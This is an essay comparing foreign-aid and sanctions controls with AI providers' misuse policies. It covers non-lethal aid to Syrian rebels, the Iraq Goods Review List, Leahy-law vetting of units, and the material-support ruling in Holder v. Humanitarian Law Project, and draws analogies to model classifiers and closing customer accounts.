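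AI providers must also consider how easily a customer could get from a permitted function to a forbidden one. A reactor operator who wants plutonium still needs a shielded chemical plant that takes years to build. Someone who uses Fable 5 to understand and debug a program may need only a few more steps to write an exploit, and an experienced programmer might complete those steps alone or with an open-weight model. Withholding exploit writing should therefore hinder novices much more than experts, and it probably gives less protection than withholding reprocessing does.

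Suppliers also can't take back what recipients have learned. The American right of return covers reactors, fuel and plutonium, but an engineer trained in the United States keeps his skills when cooperation ends. An AI provider is in a somewhat better position, because a customer who relied on the model to do the work loses that help when the provider closes the account, though the customer keeps the code and explanations the model has already produced.

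Miller's argument gives providers a reason to keep serving customers they don't fully trust, as long as they monitor them. But the threat of closing an account works only if the customer has no good substitute, and a programmer can change models in an afternoon, far more easily than a country can replace its reactor fuel supplier.

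## Foreign aid: non-lethal supplies, reviewed goods and vetted recipients

Foreign aid donors often want to help a government or an armed movement without making it better at hurting people. The United States gave Syrian rebels equipment that it classed as non-lethal. The UN Security Council let most civilian goods into Iraq and examined only those with possible military uses. Under the US Leahy laws, officials check the recipient's human rights record instead of the goods. American law forbids giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, on the grounds that it may free money and people for violence.

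### Non-lethal aid to the Syrian opposition

The term "non-lethal" refers to what a product is designed to do. A US law on surplus military supplies for humanitarian relief, section 2557 of title 10, counts property as non-lethal if it isn't a weapon, ammunition or other equipment designed to kill or seriously injure people. Officials used the term in much the same way for aid to the Syrian rebels. The Washington Times (2013) lists communications equipment and body armour among the supplies, and the BBC's *US and UK suspend non-lethal aid for Syrian Rebels* also mentions medicine and vehicles.

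All of these can help an armed group to fight. A commander can direct an attack by radio, and his men can bolt a machine gun to a truck. Restricting aid to non-lethal supplies therefore limits how directly a donor contributes to violence, but not how much. In Syria, donors favoured such supplies mainly because they would do less damage if they went astray. The United States and European countries were reluctant to send weapons directly because jihadists linked to al-Qaeda might get hold of them.

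Supplies went astray on 6 December 2013, when fighters from the Islamic Front, a new alliance of six Islamist rebel groups, took over bases and warehouses at Bab al-Hawa, on the border with Turkey. The sites belonged to the Supreme Military Council of the Free Syrian Army, which Western governments supported. Al Arabiya's *U.S. halts non-lethal aid to northern Syria* (2013) reported that the warehouses contained both lethal and non-lethal supplies, although the donors' rules treated them as separate categories.

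By 11 December the United States and Britain had suspended non-lethal aid to northern Syria. The White House said it was consulting the council to find out what had happened to the American equipment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Islamic Front said it had come at the council's request after armed gangs attacked the warehouses. The Front also said that an officer had handed over the keys and that an unknown group had already emptied one of the stores. If this is true, some of the supplies went to people whom neither the donors nor the Front could identify.

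The equipment was still non-lethal after the takeover, because that label doesn't depend on who has the equipment. Donors had to judge the recipient separately, and they reached different conclusions. Britain suspended its aid because the situation was unclear, while France continued to supply the main opposition coalition, according to DW's *US, UK suspend some FSA aid*. The suspension kept further supplies from the Front but couldn't recover those the council had already lost.

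Robinson (2013) reported in *US Suspends Non-Lethal Aid for Syrian Rebels* that humanitarian aid continued. The UN and private organisations coordinated that aid, so it didn't pass through the council's warehouses. Medicine for the rebels therefore came under the suspension, while medicine for civilians presumably didn't. The donors were distinguishing aid by recipient and delivery route, although the category's name refers only to the goods.

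### The Goods Review List for Iraq

Iraq had been under UN sanctions since it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Under the later oil-for-food programme, it could sell oil and buy humanitarian goods with the proceeds, but members of the Security Council's sanctions committee could hold up a contract if they suspected military use. Critics blamed the sanctions for severe hardship among civilians. Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq one after the other, resigned in protest in 1998 and 2000.

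The Goods Review List was meant to speed up deliveries without letting military equipment through. The Security Council approved a first version in November 2001, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months* (2001). It adopted revised procedures on 14 May 2002. By then the list was 300 pages long, according to *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*.

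A supplier had to describe its goods in detail. UN officials, helped by weapons inspectors and the IAEA, checked whether the contract included anything on the list. If it didn't, the officials could approve it themselves. If it did, experts assessed the listed item, such as certain advanced telecommunications equipment, and the sanctions committee approved or refused it. The committee had to be satisfied that the item was for civilian use only, and military goods remained banned.

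The main change affected goods that nobody had thought about. A government could delay almost any contract under the old procedure by raising a concern. The new procedure let the committee examine a product only if the Council had listed that type of product, and exporters could check the list in advance. The list worked a little like the two-stage classifiers on Fable 5, in which a first check that uses little compute selects the requests that get a closer look.

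A list can't show whether a particular pump will go to a waterworks or a weapons plant, so the committee still had to judge how listed goods would be used. A hospital that needed a listed part had to wait, even if its purpose was obviously peaceful. The list also had to be specific enough to leave out ordinary goods and broad enough to cover substitutes, which helps explain its length.

The Council expected the list to restrict too much in some places and too little in others. In December 2002 it changed the biological, chemical and missile-related parts by 13 votes to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002). The resolution, the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1454 (2002)*, provided for two thorough reviews within about six months and regular ones after that.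 The committee was to recommend deletions as well as additions, whereas the US computer limits had mostly moved only when a new product was about to exceed them. The American-led invasion of March 2003 came less than ten months after the list took effect, too soon to learn whether regular reviews would have kept it accurate.

### How the Leahy laws vet a unit

In the 1970s, Congress tried to stop security assistance to governments with poor human rights records. The later Leahy laws apply to individual units of a country's security forces, so American officials can refuse to train one battalion while they continue to help the rest of the army. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), a briefing for Congress, traces the laws to spending provisions that Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored in the 1990s. One law now covers assistance under the main foreign-aid and arms-export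 acts, which the State Department oversees, and the other covers Defense Department assistance.

Vetting begins at the American embassy in the recipient's country. Staff there run consular, political and human rights checks and assess how credible any allegations are. If one police officer is to attend a training course, embassy staff must also vet the officer's unit. In most cases, officials in Washington then make further checks. They handle the cases in an online database called INVEST, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

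Officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. Both laws require only "credible information" that the unit committed a gross violation, not a conviction or proof that would satisfy a court. In spending laws up to the 2024 financial year, Congress defined this as information that "supports a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred". It added that officials may not judge the information solely by certain factors, such as whether its source has criticised American policy.

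This low standard makes sense because the penalty is losing a benefit rather than going to prison. If officials wrongly bar a unit, it loses a training course or some equipment until they correct the mistake, but if they wrongly clear a unit that tortures prisoners, the United States may make it better at capturing people.

When officials find credible information, the unit can't receive assistance. The embassy tells the host government and urges it to hold the perpetrators accountable. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2378d, the State Department's version of the law, assistance can resume if the Secretary of State reports to Congress that the government is taking "effective steps" to bring the perpetrators to justice. The Defense Department's law requires "all necessary corrective steps", but has exceptions for disaster relief and other emergencies. The Secretary of Defense can also waive the ban in "extraordinary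 circumstances", and must report any waiver or exception to Congress within 15 days.

The chance to restore a barred unit's eligibility gives a government a reason to prosecute its own officers, but the government needs to know what the unit did. Keith and Uppal (2025), of the advocacy group Human Rights First, want the State Department to publish its reasons when it names a barred unit, so that the unit's government knows how to make it eligible again.

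### Refusals and gaps

Officials reject very few cases. NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting* summarises the State Department's report for the 2024 financial year. The department completed 227,571 cases, though the published categories add up to 227 fewer.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 222,358 | 97.7% |
| Rejected on human rights grounds | 96 | 0.04% |
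| Rejected for other reasons | 186 | 0.1% |
| Suspended for further human rights checks | 1,383 | 0.6% |
| Suspended for other reasons | 538 | 0.2% |
| Cancelled | 2,783 | 1.2% |

Embassies may avoid proposing units they expect to fail, so these figures don't prove that vetting is lax. The 96 rejections also understate how often human rights concerns block aid. Former officials told Keith and Uppal that the department formally rejects a unit only when its staff agree to do so, and suspends it when they can't agree. About one case in 154 was either rejected or suspended for human rights checks, compared with one in 2,370 that was rejected. Cases that nobody resolves within 30 days lapse automatically.

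Vetting on this scale has to be quick. Congress directed $20 million to human rights vetting that year, or about $88 per case, although this may not cover everything the embassies spent. That could pay for a database search and a short assessment, but not a field investigation.

A suspended unit gets no help but isn't named on the public list. By May 2025 the State Department had publicly named only 113 barred units, although former officials say it considers thousands ineligible. Many of those named are local police stations in Central America and the Caribbean. The Defense Department doesn't have to name any barred units.

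Vetting by unit also depends on the unit staying the same. Keith and Uppal describe a Salvadoran police unit whose killings in 2017 were well documented. American assistance reportedly continued until the Salvadoran authorities disbanded the unit in 2018. Several of its officers then moved to a new unit, which also received American support. Checking the new unit's record would not reveal what its members had done elsewhere, just as checking a new company's registration may not reveal that its owners previously ran a fraudulent one.

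Some assistance goes to a country's forces in bulk, so officials can't know in advance which unit will use it. Egypt, Israel, Jordan and Ukraine receive much of their American equipment this way. Since 2022, the State Department has had to give such governments a list of barred units and obtain a written promise not to pass the assistance to them. This safeguard depends on the quality of the department's research and on the government keeping its promise. The department's inspector general announced a review of whether the department had proper procedures for these cases and followed them (State Department OIG, 2024). OpenAI has a similar problem when a customer reaches its models through somebody else's platform.

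By February 2025 the department had barred eleven units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel, according to a GAO report that Keith and Uppal cite. Israeli cases have gone through a separate forum since 2020. Common Dreams reports that a working group that includes staff from the embassy in Jerusalem must agree by consensus that a gross violation occurred. Each participant can effectively block a finding, so the low standard of evidence may make little difference.

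In 2024 the department decided that those responsible in five Israeli units had been sufficiently punished or corrected. The law allows that outcome, so these decisions alone don't prove favouritism. But a classified inspector general's report later found a backlog of hundreds of possible Israeli violations that would take years to review, according to *Classified US Report Finds Backlog*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Reader Supported News. A unit can keep receiving equipment while its case is waiting, unless officials suspend deliveries.

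The laws also deliberately leave out self-funded purchases and corruption. The executive branch interprets "assistance" as help that American taxpayers fund, so a government can buy weapons with its own money for a unit that couldn't receive them as aid. Corruption doesn't trigger a ban, though officials may refuse assistance because of it as a matter of policy.

### Peaceful training and freed resources

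It is a crime in the United States to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. Congress raised the usual maximum sentence from 15 years to 20 in 2015. Material support includes money, weapons, training and expert advice, but not medicine or religious materials. Like a catch-all export control, the law depends on what the supplier knows. But it is enough to know that the recipient is designated or engages in terrorism, even if the supplier intends the help for something harmless.

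In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), two Americans and six organisations challenged the law before the U.S. Supreme Court. They wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the UN. They also wanted to campaign for Kurds in Turkey and for Tamils in Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers were fighting for a separate state. They argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech, but the Court ruled against them by six votes to three.

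Chief Justice John Roberts gave several reasons. The one about freed resources has the following steps:

1. Training and advice are valuable resources for an organisation.
2. An organisation that receives a resource from outside can spend its own resources on something else.
3. Terrorist organisations don't keep their peaceful and violent work separate, so they can move money and people from one to the other.
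4. The PKK and the Tamil Tigers were using violence on a large scale.
5. Training them for a peaceful purpose can therefore contribute to violence.

Roberts had good evidence for the fourth step, since the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people. For the third, he relied largely on a sworn statement by a State Department official, who said that some groups had spent charitable donations on arms and explosives. He reasoned that the law was meant to prevent attacks and that evidence about secretive groups is hard to get, so he didn't require the government to prove every step for this particular training. He also gave weight to Congress's finding that any contribution to such an organisation helps it commit crimes.

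Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the dissent, mainly disputed the second step. He accepted that gifts of money, food or computer training could free resources for violence. But he saw no obvious way that lessons on petitioning the UN would do so, and he pointed out that the official's statement was about "funds", "financing" and "goods".

Whether a gift frees money for weapons depends on what the organisation would have done without it. If the PKK had been about to pay a lawyer $20,000 for the same lessons, free lessons would save it $20,000, which it could spend on rifles. If it would never have paid for them, the free lessons save it nothing and take up its members' time. The Court had no evidence that the PKK was going to buy such training, so Breyer has the better argument on this point. An armed group always needs medicine, so a gift of medicine would free money much more reliably,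 yet Congress exempted it. That exemption is easy to defend on humanitarian grounds, but it means that even Congress didn't treat freed resources as a decisive objection.

Roberts also argued that the PKK might misuse the lessons directly. It could open negotiations to gain time to recover from a setback, or petition the UN for money and spend it on violence. Breyer replied that neither Congress nor the government had made the argument about negotiations, and that people can misuse almost any knowledge. He added that by "relief" the plaintiffs meant recognition under the Geneva Conventions, not money.

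Working with a group can also make it look more legitimate, which helps it recruit members and raise funds. Breyer thought this argument had "no natural stopping place", because people who praise the PKK independently may do even more for its reputation, and the law allows that. Roberts answered that Congress had chosen one by banning only support coordinated with the group or provided under its direction. That limit narrows the law, but it doesn't explain why coordinated praise would do more harm.

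Breyer would have required proof that a person giving this kind of help knew it was significantly likely to further terrorism, or intended it to. The law controls who receives training, and his version would instead have controlled how the training was used. It would have protected well-meaning teachers but been much harder for prosecutors to apply. Roberts rejected it because Congress had required only knowledge about the organisation.

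The argument about freed resources also applies to general-purpose AI. A ransomware gang that uses a model for bookkeeping and translation saves time it can spend on attacks, even if the provider blocks every request for an exploit. A provider that identifies such a customer has good reason to close the account, not just to block certain tasks. The argument is much weaker against a customer the provider hasn't vetted, since the Court upheld a ban on helping a limited number of named organisations, each of which could challenge its designation in court.

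### Checks after delivery

Each rule leaves a donor with something different to check once the aid has arrived.

| Rule | What it controls | What someone must check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal aid | The good | Who now holds the supplies |
| Goods Review List | The good and, for listed goods, the use | Whether listed goods serve the approved civilian purpose |
| Leahy laws | The recipient | Whether the unit commits new violations, and whether equipment reaches a barred unit |
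| Ban on material support | The recipient | Whether anyone is supporting the organisation in secret, since no lawful delivery takes place |

The United States is best at checking where its equipment is. For weapons with sensitive technology, officials are supposed to compare serial numbers and inspect storage sites every year. Even these checks fall behind when fighting starts. The Dayton Daily News reports that in November 2024 only 44 per cent of the items available for inspection in Israel had up-to-date reviews, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. An inventory can reveal that a warehouse's contents are gone, as at Bab al-Hawa, but it doesn't show how a soldier used a weapon that is still where it should be.

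GAO's *Human Rights* found that vetting recipients and verifying custody address only part of the risk that recipients will use American weapons to commit abuses. The State Department now has a process for responding to reports of civilian harm and received 617 of them between August 2023 and December 2024, but it accepted reports only from within the US government. The UN and others had identified thousands of incidents in the war between Israel and Hamas alone. GAO argues that the department should also use outside reports, as it already does in Leahy vetting through an online gateway that opened in 2022.

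The State Department also depends on Defense Department staff abroad to tell it when a recipient may have broken the conditions on American weapons. The Intercept (2025) reports that the Pentagon has flagged more than 150 such incidents since 2019, but that the State Department has reported only three violations to Congress. Many of the others may have had innocent explanations, but GAO found that the State Department's guidance set no required steps or deadlines for investigating them. Officials resolved one case after gathering information and reviewing the transfer agreements, but took no action in another. Because the department didn't consistently record what it found, Congress can't tell how many of the remaining incidents were violations.
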